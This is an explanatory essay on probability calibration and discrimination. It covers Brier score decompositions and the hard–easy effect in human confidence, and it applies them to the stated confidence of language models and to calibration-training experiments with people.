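# When outcome feedback can and cannot repair miscalibration in trained models

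## Two causes of miscalibration and how to tell them apart

A probability forecast assigns a claim a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow or 0.8 that a quiz answer is right. Weather services, doctors and statistical classifiers produce such numbers, and so do large language models, the programs behind chatbots, when prompted to state their confidence in an answer. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% are true, and miscalibrated otherwise. The most familiar form of miscalibration is overconfidence, as when claims given 90% come true only 75% of the time.

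A useful forecast needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that turn out false. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow an example of a doctor who predicts a 50% chance of a boy for every birth. About half of newborns are boys, so the doctor's calibration is perfect, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which babies will be boys. Another doctor might say "certainly a boy" or "certainly a girl" each time and be wrong fairly often, but still do better than chance. That doctor would have some discrimination despite being badly overconfident.

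Miscalibration can come from a mapping fault, where the forecaster has usable knowledge but turns it into the wrong number. If it rains on 70% of the days given a 90% chance of rain, and on 30% of the days given a 50% chance, the forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones and needs only a new scale. Miscalibration can also come, less directly, from a discriminative limit, meaning that the forecaster can only partly tell likely cases from unlikely ones. A table that replaces each stated number with a better one fixes a mapping fault, but it cannot add information that was missing from the original numbers. Whether a forecaster improves by learning how past cases turned out therefore depends a good deal on which fault it has, and a single accuracy figure is not enough to identify the fault.

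### Scoring a probability

The standard score for probability forecasts comes from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice those now reported for yes-or-no events. In today's form, the paper's ten sample forecasts score 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21.

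Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not play by reporting something other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability p and reports r. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report r affects the expected Brier score only through (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals the forecaster's believed probability p. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the believed probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper because every other report does worse. Many natural-looking scores are not proper, including the absolute difference between report and outcome. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so this score rewards exaggeration.

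Expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure in work on machine confidence, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar forecasts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Grouping forecasts also makes calibration look better than it is, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, *Beyond calibration*, 2022).

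AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen true case got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ordering. Halving every stated probability would ruin calibration without changing AUROC. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that published AUROC values for language models on factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The same paper simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing that model's errors to 5% by withholding its least certain answers would also discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%.

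### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score responds to calibration and to discrimination at once, which makes it a fair overall measure and a poor diagnostic. A score of 0.15, in an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, might come from the best probabilities anyone could give for a very uncertain event, or from poor probabilities for an event that is nearly predictable. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that tell these situations apart:

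Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The first two terms require grouping cases by stated probability and finding the share of each group that came true. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that share, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, which is the overall share of cases that come true. It measures discrimination in the units of the Brier score. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is the score a forecaster would get by stating the base rate every time. Machine-learning papers often use other names. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses "calibration loss" for reliability and "refinement loss" for the rest of the score.

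Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to calculate reliability and resolution. Reliability is the drop in the Brier score when one replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed for it. This replacement is recalibration, which corrects the probabilities without changing the underlying predictor. Resolution is the difference in Brier score between the recalibrated forecasts and a constant base-rate forecast.

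In a hypothetical test, half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, for 70% overall. Model A's confidence is 100% on every easy question and 80% on every hard one, while Model B's is 70% on every question.

On easy questions, model A's penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and one answer in ten is wrong, so the average penalty is 0.10. On hard questions, the penalty is 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one, with an average of 0.34. Averaging the two gives a Brier score of 0.22. The model's stated probabilities differ from the true frequencies by 0.1 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones. Its reliability is the average of the squares of these gaps, 0.05.

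| | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Model A, recalibrated to 90% and 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Model B, with or without recalibration | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |

Before correction, model B has the better Brier score and a perfect ECE. After correction, model A scores much better because its predictions carried information about the outcomes, while B's carried none. Such reversals are to be expected. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's result to every strictly proper score and observed that these scores can't reliably rank two miscalibrated forecasters by how much they know, because one forecaster's poor calibration may outweigh the other's poor resolution.

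When every forecast is a different number and the analyst has to sort them into bins, the formula's three parts no longer add up exactly to the score. Siegert explains that this is because the bin averages are in effect a new set of forecasts. Stone and Opel treat the uncertainty part as outside the judge's control, provided somebody else defines the event. That condition holds for rain but not for the correctness of a model's own answers. A model that goes from 70% to 90% accuracy cuts the uncertainty part from 0.21 to 0.09, so its Brier score may fall a long way even if it has become no better at predicting which of its answers are wrong.

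### A finer accounting

Model B has no resolution, but Murphy's formula cannot show why. The model may have an internal signal that differs between easy and hard questions but doesn't affect its stated confidence, or it may have no such signal. These two causes need different remedies, so the analysis has to cover the model's internal state as well as its stated confidence.

Write Y for the outcome, r for the report and x for the full evidence available. Between them stands the internal signal s, which is whatever in a person or model tracks how likely it is to be right, before this becomes a number. (Signal-detection models of confidence picture s as a noisy quantity on which the forecaster sets cut-offs.) E[Y|r] is the frequency of true cases among those with report r, and E[Y|s] and E[Y|x] are the corresponding frequencies for a given signal and for given evidence. Then

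E(r − Y)² = E(r − E[Y|r])² + E(E[Y|r] − E[Y|s])² + E(E[Y|s] − E[Y|x])² + E(E[Y|x] − Y)².

The left side is the Brier score. The term E(r − E[Y|r])² on the right is Murphy's reliability, which measures the mapping fault for a fixed set of cases. Correcting the reported probabilities shrinks only this term.

The reporting loss, E(E[Y|r] − E[Y|s])², measures the information about the outcome Y that is lost between the signal s and the report r. A model has a reporting loss if its signal is strong on some questions and weak on others but it outputs 70% for all of them. A person who feels finer degrees of confidence but answers only "sure" or "unsure" also has one, as does a model whose stated number varies randomly for the same signal.

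The extraction loss, E(E[Y|s] − E[Y|x])², measures how much of the information in the evidence the forecaster fails to extract. A doctor who has a patient's temperature chart but doesn't know that fever points to pneumonia has this kind of loss. The last term, E(E[Y|x] − Y)², is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster used the evidence perfectly.

The report, the internal state or the evidence can limit how well a model discriminates. The reporting loss, the extraction loss and the remaining uncertainty add up to Murphy's uncertainty term minus his resolution term.

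The formula follows from applying one fact three times. If a guess g depends only on some information u, its mean squared distance from Y is its mean squared distance from E[Y|u] plus the mean squared distance from E[Y|u] to Y, because once u is fixed, g is a constant and Y varies around its own average. Applying this to the report r, with u = r, separates out reliability. Applying it to E[Y|r], with u as the signal and the report together, separates out the reporting loss. This second step assumes that any noise in r is independent of Y given s, so the report adds no information about the outcome once the signal is known. The third application is to E[Y|s], with u = x, and assumes that s depends only on x. Neither assumption is very demanding. For example, if a language model detects a mistake in its answer while composing the confidence statement, that information counts as part of the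 signal.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the general rule behind this for any proper score: each time information passes to a coarser level, the loss gains a nonnegative term. Their levels run from the classifier's score to the features it sees and then to a hidden state of the world, and the internal signal can be added as another level. They assume that the classifier's score is a fixed function of the features, but a language model that samples its words at random may give 70% on one run and 85% on the next. Bröcker's notion of sufficiency covers such reports. One forecast is sufficient for another if someone who saw only the first could imitate the second's statistical behavior by adding random noise. The imitation can never have more resolution than the original, and for the same reason a report can never have more resolution than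 the signal behind it.

The boundary between extraction loss and remaining uncertainty depends on what counts as evidence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that the "irreducible" part of a loss is irreducible only for a given set of features, and that richer features or better data can lower it. The answer to a quiz question is already settled, so the remaining uncertainty is not randomness but whatever cannot be determined from the question and everything the model had the chance to learn.

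### Looking behind the report

Three quite different models could produce model B's constant 70%. The table compares them with model A, assuming that the only evidence about model A's answers is whether the question is easy or hard.

| | Reliability | Reporting loss | Extraction loss | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Model B, if its signal separates easy from hard | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
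| Model B, if only the evidence separates them | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Model B, if nothing available separates them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The three versions of model B give the same reports on the same questions, so their Brier score, ECE, AUROC and calibration graph are identical, and no analysis of reports and outcomes alone can tell them apart. But better reporting could get the model to 0.17 only if its signal separates the questions. If the evidence separates them but the signal does not, the model must learn something new about the questions. If the evidence does not separate them either, the model needs more evidence. The literature on classifiers reaches a similar conclusion about repairs. It calls the reporting and extraction losses together the grouping loss, and *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) cites the advice to "train a new model" when that loss is the problem.

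Diagnosis therefore requires a second source of information about each case. Reliability is easy to measure by fitting a correction on one part of the data and checking how much it lowers the Brier score on another. The two parts must be separate because a correction looks better than it is on the cases used to fit it. To detect a grouping loss, Perez-Lebel and colleagues take the cases that share one score and divide them by their features. If the cases given 70% fall into one region where 60% are true and another where 80% are true, the model has given the same score to cases that their features could distinguish. This method gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, since a better division might reveal more. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data.

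To tell whether information is lost between a model's internal signal and its reported confidence, researchers have to measure the signal separately. They can ask a language model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. If either measure predicts correctness better than the recalibrated reports do, the model has information that its reports leave out. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found such a model. Its stated confidence had a low expected calibration error (ECE) because it stayed near the base rate, while agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution.

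Yona and colleagues argue that the information needed to separate right from wrong answers is often missing even from a model's internal states. They cite probes that work on one dataset and fail on the next, and errors that models make with high internal confidence. They offer this as a conjecture, which seems right, because a failed probe may mean either that the signal is absent or that the probe was too crude to find it. A successful probe is easier to interpret because it shows that the information was there.

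A method's name does not show which part of the score it changes. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, usually counts as recalibration. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tuned the temperature before the model sampled its answers, which also changed the answers and how much they agreed. This improved both calibration and discrimination, whereas correcting only the final confidence value could not have improved both.

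### What feedback can carry

Stone and Opel distinguish three kinds of feedback that a forecaster might receive. Outcome feedback is information about how each judged case turned out; in machine training, it consists of the outcomes used to compute a loss or reward. Performance feedback is a summary of past accuracy, such as a calibration graph, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. Environmental feedback is information about the subject matter itself, such as the fact that a high fever is associated with pneumonia.

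A calibration graph plots E[Y|r] against r, so it contains the information needed to remove the reliability term, but nothing about which patient has pneumonia. The fact about fever is relevant to the extraction loss, but it doesn't show whether "80%" was the right thing for the doctor to say. Outcome feedback can help with either repair. A learner can compare outcomes with past reports to work out the calibration graph, or with the evidence to work out which signs matter.

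Whether people or models do both is an empirical question that can't be settled from the form of the reward. Training on the Brier score penalises the whole sum, so the score can fall because of a change in any part of it. The easiest way to lower it may be to fix the scale and stop there. A model that gives 90% to everything and is right 70% of the time scores 0.25. It can reach 0.21 by switching to a constant 70%, without learning which questions it is more likely to get right.

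### When the mix of cases changes

A discriminative limit need not cause miscalibration on average. Bröcker proves that every conditional probability is calibrated, however little information it rests on. If a forecaster groups cases that look alike and reports the share of each group that is true, then the share of true cases among those given a particular report equals that report by construction. In the extreme, all cases look alike and the forecaster always reports the base rate. Having less information lowers such a forecaster's resolution but leaves the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, at zero.

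This protection lasts only while the mix of cases stays the same. If model B gets only the hard questions, it still outputs 70% but is right half the time, so it is 20 points overconfident. Its Brier score on those questions is 0.29, of which 0.25 is uncertainty and 0.04 is reliability. On the easy questions alone it is 20 points underconfident, and reliability is again 0.04. When the questions were mixed, this same 0.04 counted as lost discrimination. The model has not changed, but under the new mix the loss appears in the reliability term, where a mapping fault would also appear.

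Recalibrated model A stays calibrated in any mixture of hard and easy questions, because it gives 50% on hard questions and 90% on easy ones, and its accuracy on each type matches those numbers. Its discrimination does depend on the mixture. On hard questions alone it always outputs 50%, so its AUROC drops from 0.74 to 0.5.

Real question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty. In an example from *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), a confidence score that is perfectly calibrated overall may be too high for citations to the academic literature and too low for the capitals of US states. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across several question sets. Models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but on the easiest version of one task they stated 80.5% and were right 92.0% of the time, so testing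 only that version would have made them look underconfident.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that calibration depends on both the confidence function and the distribution of cases, so a function that is calibrated overall can be badly miscalibrated on a subset. Its most extreme example keeps only the questions a model got wrong, so any confidence above zero is overconfidence. This selection uses the outcomes themselves, so no forecaster could prepare for it. Selection by topic or difficulty is a fairer test, because a forecaster with better discrimination could pass it.

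When a medical model moves to a hospital with different patients, whether its discrimination or its calibration should hold depends on whether it makes prognoses or diagnoses. A prognostic model predicts a later outcome from a patient's present condition. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), the move should change such a model's discrimination but not its calibration. Recalibrated model A behaves this way. A diagnostic model infers a disease from the symptoms it causes. If the disease is more common in the new hospital but produces the same symptoms, calibration fails but AUROC stays the same, because it compares sick with healthy patients regardless of how many there are of each. The prognosis rule assumes that the model already responds to the features that differ between the hospitals, as model B shows.

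It need not respond to every feature. Multicalibration means calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that it carries over to a new mix of inputs if the groups are rich enough to describe how the new mix differs from the old. Two groups would be enough for models A and B. Grouping cases also helps explain why a correction worked in training but failed on new material. Among cases of one familiar type that received the same report, we can compare the share that came true in training with the share that came true on the new material. If the two shares agree for every type and every report, only the proportions of the types have shifted, and the correction failed because the model gives the same report to types that differ, which is a discriminative limit. This happens with model B, which gets 50% of hard questions and 90% of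 easy ones right in any mix. If the shares differ, either the relation between report and outcome has changed or the types are too coarse to describe the new mix.

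## The hard–easy effect: one confidence scale for questions of unequal difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Model B, with its constant 70% confidence, shows an extreme form of it. In the usual experiment, participants choose between two answers to each question and state the probability that they are right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

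The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported the effect in 1977, but they had sorted questions by how many participants got them right. This exaggerates the effect, because a question that people happen to miss counts as hard and also makes them look overconfident. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), they classified the questions by difficulty in advance. The 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events came first. Each question compares two numbers and should be harder when the numbers are similar, so they labeled as easy the 250 questions whose numbers had the largest ratios, and the rest as hard.

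Participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. Of the 12 untrained participants, 11 were overconfident on the test as a whole, but 10 were underconfident on the easy half. Untrained participants were right 60% of the time when they called an answer to an easy question a pure guess.

To measure sensitivity to difficulty, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the difference in average confidence between the two halves by the difference in accuracy. The ratio is 1 for an ideal judge and 0 for one who ignores difficulty. They compared the untrained group with 15 people who had earlier received calibration training and with eight experts who knew the research on overconfidence. The "crossover" in the table is the accuracy at which each group would be neither over- nor underconfident, estimated from a straight line through its results on the two halves.

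| Group | Accuracy | Crossover | Reliability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 78% | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | 63% | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | 58% | 0.010 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best reliability score, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected this was luck. The test was about as hard as the material the group had trained on, so it fell near their crossover. An easier test would have made them look underconfident. The experts were all underconfident, apparently because they had overcorrected for a bias they knew about, yet they responded to difficulty better than anyone else. We therefore can't learn much about a group from one calibration result without knowing how hard the test was, which is why Stone and Opel controlled for difficulty in their experiment with art slides.

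### A model with cutoffs

In 1980, William Ferrell and P. J. McGoey proposed the decision-variable partition model to explain the effect. In this model, a quantity x represents the evidence that a question brings to the judge's mind. The sign of x shows which of two answers the evidence favors, and its absolute value, |x|, is the strength of the evidence. The judge picks the favored answer, then converts the strength into a stated probability using cutoffs that divide the range of strengths into bands, each with its own probability. For example, the judge might say 50% below the first cutoff, 60% between the first and the second, and so on up to 100%.

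Suppose that x has a normal distribution with variance 1, and that its mean is d'/2 when the first answer is right and −d'/2 when the second is. The parameter d' measures how far apart the two distributions are, so a larger d' means an easier set of questions. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the favored answer is right equal the ratio of the two normal curves at x, which is exp(d'|x|). The chance of being right at strength |x| is therefore

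1 / (1 + exp(−d'|x|)).

At a strength of 1, this probability is 88% on the easier set (d' = 2) and 73% on the harder one (d' = 1), so the same feeling of conviction should be reported as a different percentage on each set. A report of 80% is correct at a strength of 0.69 on the easier set and 1.39 on the harder one. A judge who moves from the easier set to the harder one therefore has to double every cutoff to stay calibrated. In Ferrell and McGoey's account, the hard–easy effect appears because judges leave the cutoffs where they were or move them too little.

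Suppose a judge sees an equal mix of questions from the two sets, cannot tell which set a question comes from, and learns from outcomes how often answers are right at each strength of evidence. At a strength of 1, the judge's confidence will settle at about 80%, which is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones.

| | Accuracy | Share right at strength 1 | Learned confidence at strength 1 | Average learned confidence |
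|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set (d' = 2) | 84% | 88% | 80% | 79% |
| Hard set (d' = 1) | 69% | 73% | 80% | 74% |

On the mixture this judge is perfectly calibrated. More outcomes from the same mixture would only make the 80% estimate more precise, because 80% of answers at that strength are right. The judge's sensitivity to difficulty is about 0.3. With d' set to match the accuracies in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's test, the same calculation gives about 0.2, somewhat less than the 0.37 of their untrained group. Some people may have had a partial sense of difficulty, although a judge whose confidence rises too steeply with strength would also get a higher figure. Their trained group received calibration feedback after each of 3 or 11 sessions of 200 questions but was no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people, which is also consistent with the calculation.

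A cue to difficulty would help. This can be any difference between the sets that the judge can notice. With a cue, the judge can keep two scales and say 88% in one case and 73% in the other. But the incentive to learn the cue is weak. In this example, knowing which set each question came from would lower the Brier score by only about 0.003, even though average confidence is off by five points on each set.

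The missing cue can be a mapping fault or a discriminative limit. If a judge has long worked on one set of questions and knows it, but still uses cutoffs from another, the fault is in the mapping, and outcomes from the new set provide enough information to repair it. When questions from different sets are mixed without labels, the limit is discriminative. As with model B, it may lie in the report, the internal signal or the evidence.

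Some evidence points to a reporting loss in people. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* cites experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues in which participants guessed their total score on a set of questions fairly accurately, although their confidence in individual answers predicted it poorly. They knew something about the set's difficulty that those confidence ratings did not reflect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought that using such knowledge might take an unnatural second step, in which people who feel fairly sure of an answer lower their stated confidence because the question looks hard. Both researchers were more sensitive to difficulty than the average expert, but neither had consciously taken that step, and they did not know how they had adjusted for difficulty.

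People may not fully account for even an obvious cue when they state their confidence. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 45 people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball from 12 spots on a court. Among throws with the same stated confidence, the longer ones went in less often, so the shooters had not fully accounted for distance. A calibration curve that pools all distances hides this. The data don't show a simple hard–easy effect, though, because from the side of the court, people overestimated their chances less as the distance grew.

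### Is the model only a redescription?

Bjorkman, Juslin and Winman (1995), in *Reply to William R. Ferrell's paper*, objected that the model only restates the hard–easy effect in other terms. If the data show the effect, a model fitted to them must have cutoffs that moved too little. They found little in the model to help answer the psychological question of why the cutoffs are where they are.

They also had data that fixed cutoffs cannot reproduce. Their participants had compared pairs of weights or rectangles, and they were underconfident on every set:

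| Set | Accuracy | Underconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, easy | 88.5% | 11.8 points |
| Weights, hard | 78.2% | 11.5 points |
| Rectangles, easy | 74.7% | 14.5 points |
| Rectangles, hard | 66.7% | 11.9 points |

With fixed cutoffs, underconfidence should shrink steadily as the task gets harder. Here it barely changed for weights, and it was still large for rectangles at a level of accuracy where people answering knowledge questions are usually overconfident. Bjorkman and colleagues concluded that perceptual and factual judgments need separate models. Harvey (1997) notes that other researchers have found overconfidence in perceptual judgments and prefer a single theory, so this question is not settled either.

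The objection seems right about a model whose cutoffs the analyst fits after the fact. It is weaker against the account in which the judge learns from a mixture of easy and hard questions, because that account explains why the cutoffs stay fixed (the judge can't tell when to move them) and implies that a usable cue to difficulty should reduce the effect.

### Questions that mislead

Another explanation is that the test questions are unrepresentative. Most of what people know about a subject such as geography is a set of rough rules that usually work. An experimenter who searches an almanac for good quiz questions will tend to pick surprising ones, where the rules fail. One such question is "Is New York farther north than Rome?" New York has colder winters, and colder places are usually farther north, but Rome is farther north than New York. Someone whose confidence matches how often the rule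 works in general will be overconfident on a test full of exceptions.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, checked this against the published studies. They compared 95 question sets that experimenters had selected, or whose origin was unclear, with 35 drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively.

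The random sets may have been easier, in which case the hard–easy effect would explain the difference. Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell made this argument in 1996 in support of the cutoff model. They tested the rival accounts with difficult question sets and again found overconfidence, with the switch to underconfidence at about 75% accuracy. As Juslin and colleagues point out, random error in people's statements would put the switch in the same place, so this result does not distinguish between the accounts. Juslin and colleagues also compared selected and random sets matched at 65% accuracy, and found overconfidence of 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore had an effect beyond that of difficulty, but half of the overconfidence remained without it.

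Overconfidence that comes from how the questions were selected is an artefact of the test and doesn't show that people are poorly calibrated in everyday life. Their confidence scale was correct for the usual mix of ordinary cases and exceptions, but the experimenter gave them a different mix. Still, they were as confident about the exceptions as about the ordinary cases, which shows that their ability to tell the two apart is limited.

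### Random error and regression

In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that apparent overconfidence can arise without any bias. They assumed that each person forms a perfectly calibrated judgment and then makes a random error when stating it as a number.

Suppose that a third of the questions warrant 50% confidence, a third 75% and a third 100%. The judge states the warranted number half of the time and each of the other two numbers a quarter of the time. Of the answers given 100% confidence, half warrant it, a quarter warrant 75% and a quarter warrant 50%, so only 81% are right. Of the answers given 50% confidence, 69% are right. A calibration graph would show overconfidence at the top of the scale and underconfidence at the bottom.

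Sorting the same answers by the confidence they warrant reverses the pattern. The judge's stated confidence averages 81% on questions that warrant certainty and 69% on pure guesses. The judge is now underconfident on the easiest questions and overconfident on the hardest, which is the hard–easy effect. It arises because the scale runs from 50% to 100%, so error can only lower a warranted 100% and raise a warranted 50%. Over all the questions, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

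That last fact bears on Harvey's reply that people who call overconfidence a regression artefact seem to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. Symmetrical error around the right number would not produce an average of 80% confidence with 70% accuracy, at least away from the ends of the scale.

Even if the error is not evidence of bias, it worsens the Brier score by 0.063 in the example. Replacing 100% with 81% and 50% with 69% would remove 0.023 of this, the reliability term. The other 0.039 is reporting loss, and removing it would require steadier statements of confidence. Similar noise affects the forecasts people make in tournaments.

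A further artefact comes from the arithmetic. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy enters both sides of any comparison between difficulty and overconfidence. Writing f for a test's average confidence and d for its accuracy,

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d).

The hard–easy effect appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. Merkle shows that this happens for nearly every realistic judge. Even a judge who is perfectly calibrated on each question will sometimes get more answers right by luck, which makes the test look easy and the judge look underconfident. A judge whose confidence ratings are unrelated to the questions also shows the effect. Merkle concludes that finding the effect cannot help anyone choose between theories of confidence.

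Juslin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the effect remains without these artefacts. In 17 of their own randomly drawn question sets, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each additional point of accuracy, a slope of −0.63. To remove the shared-accuracy problem, they used some of the questions in each set to measure difficulty and the others to measure overconfidence. To correct for the ends of the scale, they estimated the random error in people's statements (a standard deviation of about 14 points) and subtracted the effect it would produce. Either correction alone brought the slope to about −0.4. Both together brought it to −0.20 ± 0.27, so the remaining effect could be zero. They caution that the combined estimate depends on both sets of assumptions.

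This does not refute Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's result. Their sensitivity of 0.37 is equivalent to a slope of −0.63, and chance can explain little of that slope. They fixed the difficulty beforehand, and with 250 questions in each half, chance would typically move one person's accuracy by two or three points, but the halves differed by 24. Juslin and colleagues estimate that the ends of the scale produce a slope of only −0.22.

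The two findings may be compatible, because the question sets differed in how easily people could judge their difficulty. When one set is about the populations of countries and another is about a less familiar subject, people can judge the difficulty from the topic. The hard and easy halves of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's test covered the same topics in the same format, so participants had little besides how sure they felt to tell them which half a question belonged to. If this explains the findings, people adjust their confidence to difficulty when they can infer it from the topic, and otherwise use a single scale.

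## Calibration training with general-knowledge questions

If people's stated confidence doesn't match their accuracy on a set of questions, showing them the mismatch should help them correct it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this with two experiments in *Training for calibration* (1980). In the first, participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated the probability that each answer was right. After every session, they received detailed feedback on their calibration. The second experiment had only three training sessions.

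The training improved calibration in both experiments, and almost all of the learning followed the first round of feedback. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that, for 12 of the participants, the average reliability score improved from 0.015 to 0.005 and overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0.

A reliability score of 0.005 on 200 questions is about what a perfectly calibrated person would get. If that person's answers fall into six bands between 50% and 100%, the share of right answers in each band will differ a little from the stated probability by chance, and these differences alone produce an expected score of 0.004 to 0.005. So the miscalibration had nearly disappeared on the training material.

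About a third of participants appeared to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, so most of the gain probably came from the rest. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks, but not to two others.

Some of the improvement from training also lasted. Of the 24 people trained in the two experiments, 16 came back three months to a year later for the 500-question test that compared them with untrained people and experts. According to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, untrained people were 100% confident in 22.4% of their answers, and 85% of those answers were right. Trained people were 100% confident in 9.6% of their answers, and 96% of those were right. The untrained group's 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy on these answers adds about 0.005 to its reliability score, and the two groups' scores differed by 0.006. Most of the lasting difference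 may therefore come from trained people using "100%" more sparingly.

### A better scale or better thinking?

Koriat and colleagues divide a confidence judgment into two stages. A person first feels confident or doubtful, and then translates that feeling into a number. People are right more often when they state higher probabilities, so their feelings carry some information, and the miscalibration may come from the translation. The speed of learning in calibration training supports this, because a person can decide to say 80% instead of 90% after seeing one set of results, but learning to weigh evidence better should take longer.

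The form of the feedback also supports the translation account. During training, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff never told participants the correct answer to any question. They gave performance feedback, which showed participants how often they were right at each level of confidence. Participants could use this to correct their confidence ratings, but not to find out which facts they had wrong or which kinds of reasoning had misled them.

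A later experiment counts against the explanation that participants had misunderstood what the percentages meant until their first results cleared this up. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a research contract with the US Office of Naval Research, describes giving people extensive instructions on the meaning of confidence judgments and on the calibration measure, which had no effect on their performance. General warnings about overconfidence did not help either, so feedback on people's own results seems to have mattered.

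Koriat and colleagues nevertheless doubted that translation was the full explanation, because the training did not carry over to tasks that used the same response scale with different content. If people had learned what "80%" means, they should have been able to use it in those tasks too.

In the cutoff model of the hard–easy effect, the right number for a given strength of feeling depends on the set of questions. A person who has learned to translate feelings into numbers correctly for one kind of material will therefore be miscalibrated on another, even if translation was the only fault. This makes the failure to transfer weaker evidence of some other fault than it seems, though it does rule out a single error in the use of numbers that training could remove permanently.

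Koriat and colleagues had better evidence that people's thinking was at fault. Without giving any feedback, they asked 68 people to answer ten questions in the usual way, and then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each possible answer.

| | Usual way | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Reliability | 0.022 | 0.005 |
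| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.221 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

When they answered in the usual way, these people scored worse than the 0.233 they would have received by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence every time. Perfect recalibration would have lowered their score to 0.224. Listing reasons lowered it further because accuracy and resolution also rose, though neither increase was statistically significant. In a second experiment, people wrote down only one or two reasons after choosing an answer. Writing a reason against the chosen answer improved reliability from 0.015 to 0.009, while writing a reason for it made almost no difference.

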